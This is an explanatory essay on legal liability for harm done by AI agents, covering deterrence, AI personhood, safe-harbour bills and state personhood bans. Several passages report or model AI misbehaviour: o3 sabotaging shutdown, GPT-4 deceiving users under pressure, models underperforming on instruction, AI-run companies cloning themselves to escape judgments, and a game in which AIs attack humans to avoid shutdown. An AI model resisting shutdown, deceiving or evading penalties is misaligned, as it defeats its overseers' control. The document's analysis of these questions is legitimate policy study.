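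The first condition would stop the owner of the ten $3 million companies from saving money by splitting them, but it would do little about the deployer whose only company holds $2 million. In that case the outsider depends on the second condition, which helps only if a defect in the model caused the damage. If the agent broke into the servers because the deployer had given it reckless instructions, the outsider could not reach the developer's capital and would again have to prove that the deployer was careless.

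Whether developers could pay depends on the size of the loss. Trout estimated in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise money from investors quickly, and smaller start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since then. Any of the large developers could pay the outsider's $40 million, so making them liable for a loss of that size would give them a reason to prevent it.

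## Whether penalties can influence an AI system

Liability makes companies more careful because they have money to lose and can change what they do. It might one day have the same effect on an AI system. If the agent in the $40 million example held its $2 million itself and could lose it, it might stay away from other people's servers. A legislature might then see less need to hold the developer and deployer liable. Leibo and colleagues mention this use of personhood, which would create an "individual" for society to sanction.

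*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, compares an AI agent to a shop worker who attacks a customer. The shop can't watch every employee all the time, but the worker can prevent the attack by not committing it, so the law needs a way to penalise the worker too. This is a good reason to add a penalty for the AI, but shielding developers would be justified only if that penalty worked well enough to replace the pressure liability puts on them.

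### What deterrence requires

A speeding fine works only if it reaches the person who was driving, and that person has money, knows the speed limit and can slow down. Any of these conditions might not hold for an AI agent.

An AI agent can have something to lose even if it has no feelings, because it needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and a court that takes them away makes that goal harder to achieve. Today's agents, however, own neither. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also repeats the common objection that "you cannot put an AI system in jail".

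Even an AI agent with its own money would take into account only the $2 million it could lose, so it would skip the same precautions as an owner with few assets.

Timing is another difficulty. The price-comparison agent might finish its task in an hour, but a court might take four years to reach a judgment. A penalty that distant matters only to an agent pursuing a goal over several years.

Knowledge of the law is probably the easiest condition to meet. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used language models to repeat other researchers' experiment on human judges. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case. Four other models did so in 75 to 92 per cent of cases, which was better than the judges. Two of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, were more likely to follow a clear rule than a flexible standard, and the duty to take reasonable care is a flexible standard.

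However, applying the law to other people, as a judge does, is different from obeying it when it interferes with one's own task. Whether a model obeys the law in that situation depends largely on its training, which the developer controls, and its instructions, many of which the deployer usually writes.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law can't deter AI systems until it gives them something to lose. They discuss large-scale conflict between humans and future AI systems, not accidents like the one in the $40 million example. These systems would plan ahead, pursue goals people don't share, and be able to do great damage without being sure of winning such a conflict.

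Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that made it. The company can delete or retrain it at any time, with the courts and police on its side. A system that foresees this has a reason to disable people first, and people who foresee that have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the choice with invented scores, where higher is better:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
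|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So the AI attacks whatever it expects humans to do, and humans attack for the same reasons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000 by holding back.

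Fines and criminal penalties don't deter an AI system that already expects humans to shut it down if they can, because it already faces a worse outcome than the penalties would impose.

A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, this right gives the AI a score of 1,500 for obeying people who exploit its work. That beats the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans keep 3,500. But the result depends on the assumed scores. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right, since they could gain by violating it.

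Salib and Goldstein propose trade as the solution. A peace treaty would be worthless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack, but courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, each side would do best to take what the other delivered and give nothing back, so neither would make a deal. If a court makes whoever breaks the bargain pay damages, both sides do better by keeping it. In their model, each bargain gives each side a payoff of only 3, but the two sides can keep making bargains as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

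Contract rights alone would be of little use to an AI. It would also need property rights, so that its owner couldn't confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue in tort, so that people couldn't get better terms by threatening to destroy it. Once the AI had something to lose, a court could match the penalty to the violation by taking some of the AI's property or banning it from certain kinds of business.

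The game is less reassuring than it seems. Even with contracts, a side that is attacked does better by attacking, which earns 1,000, than by offering to trade, which earns nothing. Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but each has to trust the other to choose it. If long-run trade were worth 6,000, a side would do better to trade only if it thought the chance of an attack was below one half.

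The figure of 1,667 bargains also assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Without this assumption, more bargains can make up the difference only if future gains lose very little value, although Salib and Goldstein say that they generally would. If each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000.

People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need to live, it may do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein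 accept that their argument fails in that case.

They also accept that rights could let a dangerous AI earn enough to become unbeatable. They would therefore combine rights with duties, such as an AI's duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight. The penalty for breaching that duty would depend on how much power the AI had gained, because it might not have harmed anyone yet.

None of this is an argument for releasing developers from liability. Salib and Goldstein write that new laws holding people accountable for misusing AI "would be welcome", although they expect laws aimed only at people to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. Their proposal would not give developers a new defence, and it might expose them to more lawsuits, since an AI could sue a company that damaged it.

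Salib and Goldstein's argument also does not apply to the agent in the $40 million example, assuming the deployer can switch it off. They think giving rights to systems that people can reliably control would do little to change the risk of a catastrophe.

### Legal duties without personhood

Another approach is to design the agent to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes giving AI agents legal duties, and designing them to comply, without making them legal persons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines law-following agents as ones designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. An instruction to break into a rival's servers would be an illegal order. In the $40 million example the order is lawful, so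 the agent would have to recognise for itself that breaking in was an illegal way to carry it out.

This proposal does not depend on deterrence. A law-following agent can obey the law without having money to lose, and a copy that runs for ten minutes can obey it as well as one that runs for years. Salib and Goldstein contrast the proposal with their own approach, which relies on outside incentives such as the threat of a lawsuit.

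Training an agent to follow the law is still mainly up to its developer. A statute forbidding agents to break into computers would change little if developers had no reason to train agents to obey it. The proposal therefore includes a legal requirement to design agents to follow the law for certain uses. In practice, companies would have to meet that requirement.

Duties for agents could also make deployers easier to sue, because an agent's breach might be a tort for which its deployer is vicariously liable. The Institute for Law & AI discusses this liability in its essay on giving agents actual duties, which it contrasts with a "Fictive Approach" that compares an AI's actions to a human's and so may overlook important differences between them.

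The hard part of making an AI agent follow the law is legal judgment. If the agent stopped whenever a website's terms of use were unclear, it might barely be able to compare prices, but if it settled every doubt in favour of finishing its task, it would not be following the law in any useful sense. The workshop also discussed automated legal reasoning and the risks of "perfect enforcement".

### Which copy would be the defendant

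Before a court can penalise an AI, it has to identify which one was responsible. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical household agent that offers to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent made the decision.

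According to the article, it is easier to link an AI's action to a person or company, which a claimant must do to sue them, than to penalise the AI, because the penalty has to affect whatever made the decision. Suppose Betty commits crimes and the courts always blame her twin sister, Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and the courts have to punish both to deter them.

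Copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins. The article cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction to allow the shutdown used "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. Some models may therefore behave differently when another copy would survive. Threatening a penalty as severe as permanent shutdown may also produce resistance instead of obedience.

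Suppose the agent in the $40 million example works through twenty copies and one of them breaks in. Deleting that copy may be no penalty if it was going to stop running that evening anyway. Taking the $2 million the copies share deters that copy only if its goal depends on the money. If the developer has replaced the model by the time of the trial, the court could penalise the new version, but that threat would have deterred the old version only if it had a goal that the new one would continue to pursue.

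*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, which humans would own and AIs would run. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to act on its behalf. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. Companies that chose badly would eventually run out of money. Those that survived would each behave enough like a single agent for a fine to influence them.

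This works better for contracts than for break-ins. A supplier can reject an order that has no certificate, but an agent doesn't need a certificate to overwrite a stranger's servers, so the servers' owner would still need other evidence to connect the damage to the company. Under the selection process, a badly run company may also hurt people before it fails and then have no money left to pay them.

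### How an AI could escape the penalty

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who warned in 2017 of a "legal black hole", argued that holding a robot liable could leave victims without redress and let people use the robot to escape responsibility. Something similar has happened without any robots. The International Tin Council, an organisation that governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 and owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not make the member governments pay, because the council was a separate legal person. (The creditors later got part of the money in a settlement.)

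In *The Rights Monster* (2026), neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre argue that giving personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. According to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026), they warn that AI-run companies could hold corporate rights and avoid accountability by cloning themselves.

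An AI agent running a company that faces a $40 million judgment could start a new company run by a copy of itself, move the money there and leave the debt with the old company. Human owners try this too, and courts can often reverse transfers made to cheat creditors. But the creditors have to find out where the money went. Even if a court reversed the transfer, the new company could still use its copy of the agent, which may be its most valuable asset.

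A company could also treat penalties as a business expense. Suppose a company with $2 million could earn $300,000 from a break-in, with a one-in-ten chance that a court would take the whole $2 million. The expected penalty is $200,000, so the company would go ahead if it cared only about money. Raising the fine to $20 million would make no difference, because the court could still take only $2 million. If human managers had ordered the break-in, a court could also send them to prison.

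*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI-run company already has an off switch, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. But dissolving the company does not delete the model, and somebody could register another company the next day. To stop the model, a court would probably have to give orders to the developer or whoever runs the servers. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations include control by natural persons, which would give courts a human to hold responsible.

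### What experiments have found

Some evidence suggests that a stated risk can change a model's behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation and gave it an insider tip. They varied the stated risk of getting caught, and the model used the tip less often when that risk was higher. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and nothing it owned was at stake. *How to Count AIs* refers sceptical readers to an interactive simulation of how language models respond to changing legal incentives, but a demonstration is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

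In one study of a simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most of the AI agents that received a sanction committed another crime, and the median time until the next crime was one hour of game time. However, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than something to avoid. The result therefore mostly reflects one agent with bad instructions, and the figures do not show how often Anchor would have offended without sanctions. The paper suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goals people give an agent than on what happens to it after it offends.

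Instructions and obstacles clearly affect how AI models behave. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tested seven models that anyone can download, in an experiment with 39,165 planned episodes. All seven underperformed on selected work when researchers explicitly told them to. The researchers also blocked the normal way of doing a task. In 18 of 21 comparisons, models took a risky route more often when the block was permanent than when they could wait for it to clear. These findings are not about penalties, but a price-comparison agent that reaches a login page faces a similar obstacle, and its deployer can give it a safe way to stop and ask for help.

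None of these experiments directly tests whether legal liability deters an AI system. To find out, researchers could let agents earn and keep money over many tasks, tell some of them that they would lose it if they broke into other systems, and compare them with identical agents that faced no such loss. They could also vary whether the loss fell on the copy that broke in, a later version or the owner. Without evidence from such experiments, a legislature would have little basis for letting people sue the AI instead of its makers.

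Even good results would apply only to the models tested. A developer that no longer had to pay for break-ins would have less reason to make sure its next model responded to penalties.

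## Safe harbours that developers earn by meeting safety conditions

A legislature can pass a safe harbour that protects developers from some legal claims if they meet stated conditions. This does not require giving an AI system money, duties or anything to lose. Lawmakers in Illinois, California and the US Congress have introduced such bills since 2025, but none of the three safe harbours has become law.

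### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill defines a developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A deployer that only buys access to somebody else's model would get no protection.

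The shield covers only "critical harms", in which the model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also have resulted from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

The Illinois rule on autonomous conduct is nearly the opposite of California's AB 316, which bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. In Illinois, a developer would want to prove that its system acted autonomously, because its protection from liability could depend on it.

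To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a careless developer can still qualify. The developer must also have published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report at release that summarises its test results and what it did about the risks it found. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, safeguards and cybersecurity. It must state whether outsiders will assess the model, but outside assessment is not required. The developer may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.

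A developer need not publish anything for a new model if it expects no material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with a similar law in another state is enough too. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so complying with that law could earn them the shield if an Illinois court considered it similar enough.

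### OpenAI's support and its reversal

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. Its spokesperson told Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

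Two law professors told Munis that the bill required too little of developers. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said it would give them near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't affect its liability for highly dangerous activities. Developers can already be liable for ordinary carelessness, whether or not courts would count AI development as one of those activities, so the bill would have lowered the current standard.

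In May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the statement from written testimony by the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had not commented on the safe harbour, and some people took its silence as an endorsement.

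This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 requires developers to publish safety protocols and reports only as a condition of the shield, so without the shield they could ignore nearly all of the bill. Transformer notes that the bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The Illinois Senate never voted on the bill. The committee deadline was extended four times before the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 showed no change in July.

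Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law requires the leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow those plans. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that only state officials can enforce the law. An injured outsider would still need to bring an ordinary claim such as negligence.

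### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 for AI tools that licensed professionals use. Under the bill, if a doctor relied on a diagnostic program that missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but usually could not sue the developer.

In return, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* would require much more disclosure than SB 3444. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden prompts and guidance for human raters. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Professionals would also get a clear account of the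 product's known failures.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) presents the bill as providing "predictable standards" without "blanket immunity". Professionals would keep their duty to check the AI's output. This works best when a careful doctor would have caught the AI's mistake, because the patient can then recover damages from the doctor. If no careful doctor could have caught it, the patient may have nobody to sue, even if the developer was careless.

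The bill's definition of "developer" includes a company that sells a product under its own brand, even if another company built the underlying technology. Some businesses that would ordinarily count as deployers could therefore qualify for the immunity.

California's SB 813 began with the broadest shield of the three. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certification would be a complete defence to any claim except one of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that this would protect deployers and users as well as developers. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian,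 the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill even though their members might have used the defence. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning.

| | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act | California SB 813 (March 2025) |
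|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in property damage, through a listed weapon or autonomous criminal conduct | Errors when a licensed professional uses AI to serve a client | Any personal injury or property damage |
| Condition | Publish a safety plan and test summary, and follow the plan before release | Publish a model card and instructions, and describe known failures | Have the model or application certified |
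| Protection | Immunity unless intentional or reckless | Immunity unless reckless or wilful | Complete defence except for intentional misconduct |
| Who checks | Usually nobody before a lawsuit | Nobody before a lawsuit | A private certifier |
| Status | Back in committee since May 2026 | No action recorded after its introduction | Enacted in September 2026 without the defence |

AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the federal bill and no action after its introduction.

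SB 813 passed, but legislators first removed the defence that shielded developers. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace it with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The presumption would have given developers very little, because a plaintiff could overcome it with evidence of carelessness, which negligence plaintiffs have to produce anyway. By January 2026 the summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption.

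The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for designating expert auditors. Companies don't have to use these auditors. If a company does and is later sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for something similar in 2025, when they told the committee that courts could already consider whether a company had met a meaningful safety standard.

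### Federal pre-emption as a shield

Congress could also limit liability through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Since American tort law is mainly state law, a broad override could remove most claims against developers without requiring anything in return. The RISE Act's narrower override would apply only where a developer had earned the immunity, and it would still allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

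Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the proposal would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Negligence law applies to everyone, so the outsider in the $40 million example could probably still sue. But a developer might try to revive the defence that its model acted alone by arguing that AB 316 targets AI development. A deployer would find this harder to argue, because the part of AB 316 that applies to users of AI has little to do with development.

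*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws and given AI companies a federal duty of care. That duty could replace the lost state claims only if victims, not just the government, could enforce it. Congress seems to have moved away from broad pre-emption since then. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that none of the three major frontier AI proposals would override stronger state laws.

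### Whether publishing a plan shows care

A developer can follow its own safety plan exactly and still be careless. Suppose its plan promises ten simulated tests of whether an agent will break into other people's computers, while its competitors run ten thousand. In a negligence case, a jury could decide that ten tests were far too few, even though the developer had kept its promise. SB 3444 would in effect let the developer set the standard for its own conduct, making that finding irrelevant if the model did enough damage to trigger the shield.

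The recklessness exception might apply to a developer that saw alarming results and released the model anyway, and the published reports could help prove it. But the exception also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for dangers, since recklessness is difficult to prove when nobody at the company knew of the risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar criticism of SB 813, saying that a deployer would be safer from liability if it did not examine a certified product for dangers. It also warned that developers would have little financial reason to do more than certification required.

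Outside certification is better evidence of care than a developer's own plan, though its value as evidence depends on who pays the certifier. The committee feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards. The enacted version of SB 813 lets an auditor charge market rates but forbids it to accept payment that depends on the result. Even so, a strict auditor may lose the next year's contract to a lenient one.

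Any safety standard can also go out of date, and the bills handle this differently. Under SB 3444, the shield depends only on whether the developer followed its protocol before release. A developer that discovers a month later that its agents can break into servers keeps the shield unless leaving the model on the market is reckless. Under the RISE Act, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses the immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused.

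The original SB 813 largely let certifiers decide how long a certificate lasted and which updates required a new one. Fathom argued that certifiers could adjust their oversight as the technology changed, whereas ordinary regulation is static. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of outdated standards, but withdrawing a certificate takes time. A coalition of advocacy groups noted that a developer would still have its shield after the certifier had begun to withdraw approval.

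### Who bears the loss

Victims bear any loss that a developer no longer has to pay, unless they can recover it from someone else. Under SB 3444, that would usually be a deployer, which the bill does not protect. A careless deployer might have to pay the victims without being able to recover a share from an equally careless developer. If the deployer took every reasonable precaution, the victims would get only what the company holding the agent could pay.

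The $1 billion threshold could also let a developer owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a flaw in one model leads agents to break into many firms' servers, doing $40 million of damage at each. If they hit 24 firms, a careless developer could owe the full $960 million. If they hit 25, the total reaches $1 billion and the developer could owe nothing. SB 3444 does not make clear whether a court should add separate break-ins together. If so, a developer sued over $960 million of damage would have reason to look for further damage that brings the total to $1 billion.

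SB 3444 would also give developers less reason to prevent disasters, extending the judgment-proof problem to companies that could afford to pay.

### The case for safe harbours

Developers and investors value certainty. A company that knows in advance what it has to do can plan for the cost, whereas a jury judges its precautions years later, after something has gone wrong. The RISE Act's disclosure rules would give a developer a fairly clear list of requirements, but every shield that excludes recklessness leaves room for a long dispute about what the company's employees knew. A vague certification standard would also provide less certainty than its supporters expect, as the California Chamber's complaint suggests.

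A shield can also give developers a reason to disclose information they would otherwise keep secret. This argument has weakened for basic safety plans, since California and Illinois now require large developers to publish them without offering immunity. It is stronger for the RISE Act, because few companies would want to publish their products' hidden instructions and the guidance they give to raters. A doctor could use that information to avoid mistakes, so patients might gain something in exchange for the claims they lose.

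Supporters can also argue that one catastrophe should not bankrupt a company whose products benefit millions of people. As with personhood, that argument supports only a cap on liability. If Illinois had capped a careless developer's liability at $1 billion, the developer would have paid the 25 victims in the example in full, but only a quarter of the loss in a $4 billion disaster.

### How American nuclear law differs

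Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States has capped the nuclear industry's liability for accidents while making sure that money is available for victims. Before the Act, private companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk.

The operator of a large commercial reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions make around $16 billion available. The companies owe nothing beyond that amount, but Congress has promised to consider what further compensation victims need. The insurance also covers suppliers, so it protects a reactor's manufacturer much as a similar scheme might protect an AI model's developer.

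After a sufficiently serious accident, operators must also give up the argument that they were not at fault. Federal regulators decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not serious enough, although insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

In a $4 billion nuclear accident, insurance would pay the first $500 million and each reactor's operator would contribute about $37 million. Under SB 3444, a developer whose model caused the same damage could owe nothing. The nuclear arrangement also gives every operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

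The Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, would be difficult to copy for AI. If five developers had to share the same $3.5 billion, each would owe $700 million. Investigators can usually tell which reactor has had an accident, but several companies' models may have contributed to one AI disaster. Federal regulators also license and monitor reactors, so nuclear safety does not depend mainly on fear of lawsuits. Price-Anderson also gives companies less reason to prevent accidents that cost more than the cap. But it shows that a legislature can relieve an industry of unlimited liability without leaving victims of a catastrophe unpaid.

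### Safe harbours compared with personhood

The $40 million loss in the example is below the $1 billion threshold for property damage in Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would therefore not apply, even though the agent acted without human intervention and did something that would probably be a crime if a person had done it.

The table covers a case in which the outsider can prove that the developer was careless but not reckless, and cannot prove that the deployer was careless. In this case, the company or agent that owes the damages has $2 million.

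| Rule | What the developer must do for protection | What the outsider recovers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Publish and follow a safety plan | $40m, because the loss is too small for the shield |
| RISE Act | Publish how the model works and its known failures | $40m, because no professional was serving a client |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Have the model certified | Nothing |
| SB 813 as enacted | No protection available, though an audit may help its case | $40m |
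| A fund like the nuclear one | Buy insurance and share other developers' losses | $40m |
| Personhood for the agent, with the developer released | Nothing, unless the statute adds conditions | $2m |

The first version of SB 813 would have been worse for the outsider than personhood. Its defence depended on the model being certified, so any defendant could have used it, including the company that held the agent and its $2 million. A personhood statute would at least let the outsider seek compensation from the agent's own money.

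A safe harbour has the advantage that developers must earn it by meeting safety conditions, whereas a personhood statute that released developers from liability would protect careful and careless companies equally. The deployer that owned the agent, rather than the developer, would probably have to register and fund it. A legislature could add safety conditions for developers, but the release would then effectively be a safe harbour, and making the agent a legal person would add only the agent's $2 million.

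For the largest losses, SB 3444 and personhood have almost the same effect. Suppose 30 agents share a flaw, and each causes $40 million of damage at a different firm. A separate company with $2 million holds each agent. The losses total $1.2 billion, which is above the Illinois threshold if a court adds them together. A careless developer that had published its plan and followed it would then owe nothing, and each firm would recover $2 million, as it would if the agents were legal persons and the law had released their developer.

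## Laws that bar AI personhood or place liability on developers

Several American states have banned AI personhood, partly to stop companies from blaming their software. Other laws and bills hold developers liable for harm their models cause. A legislature can pass either kind of law without the other. A ban on personhood changes almost nothing for the outsider in the $40 million example unless the law also establishes who pays.

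### States that have banned AI personhood

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws that bar AI personhood, and eight more states had bills by 1 September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Two weeks later, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Democratic state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill there, which would also confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March. That bill apparently went no further, since by June its sponsor was talking about writing new versions of his AI bills, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*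 (2026).

The four enacted laws work differently. In Idaho, AI "shall not be granted personhood". Utah forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, plants, land or the weather. North Dakota and Tennessee only define the word "person" as used in their statutes. Tennessee's definition excludes AI, algorithms, software and "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) does not count North Dakota's law as a ban.

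AI was not the main target at first. According to Liebman, Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, warned of trees that own themselves and of a planned Texas brothel whose robots would get workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", but she replaced it within about a week, seemingly because humans are animals and companies are arguably inanimate objects. The final version protects the legal status of companies.

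Laws that bar AI personhood have little immediate effect, since no state treats AI systems as persons. AI Frontiers argues that they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own. A later legislature could still repeal them. This limits their value against a liability shield, because personhood would reliably protect companies only if a legislature also released them from liability, and a legislature willing to do that would readily repeal the ban.

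### Ohio's HB 469

Ohio's bill would do more than any of the enacted laws because it also covers liability. Its sponsor, state representative Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep people and companies from shifting their culpability to AI. Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that Claggett hopes enough states will pass such bills to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide.

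The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property, marrying, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also void any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable. "The owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for harm. The developer would be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but not for a customer's misuse unless the developer was negligent or the design was defective.

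In the $40 million example, the company that holds the agent would clearly be responsible. It is less clear whether the outsider would have to prove carelessness. The bill's main rule does not mention carelessness, and *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for Ohio's legislature, summarises the bill as holding users liable for harm. But another section of the bill provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would be pointless if owners had to pay even when they supervised well.

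The outsider also needs a defendant with more than $2 million. The bill's definition of an owner includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or has authority over an AI system. The deployer could therefore be an owner even if its subsidiary holds the agent. The developer is also an owner because it created the model. But it did not direct or employ this agent, so the outsider would probably have to prove a defect.

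If a court decided that only the subsidiary was the owner, the outsider would have to pierce the corporate veil to reach the parent. HB 469 would allow this if the parent deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, used the corporate structure to obscure or deflect liability, or directly controlled decisions about the AI's development, deployment or risks while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies. A deployer that set the agent's permissions and then put it in a subsidiary to limit its losses fits the last of these fairly well. This ground would be easier to prove than the injustice Delaware judges look for, although a deployer with a Delaware subsidiary would argue that Delaware's rules apply.

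The Institute for Family Studies supports the bill's aims but criticises its drafting. The definition of AI seems to cover everything "from calculators on up", and the bill does not explain what "proper oversight" means. The institute also thinks that declaring AI "nonsentient" suggests it is more than a tool, since nobody passes laws to clarify that tools such as hammers are not persons.

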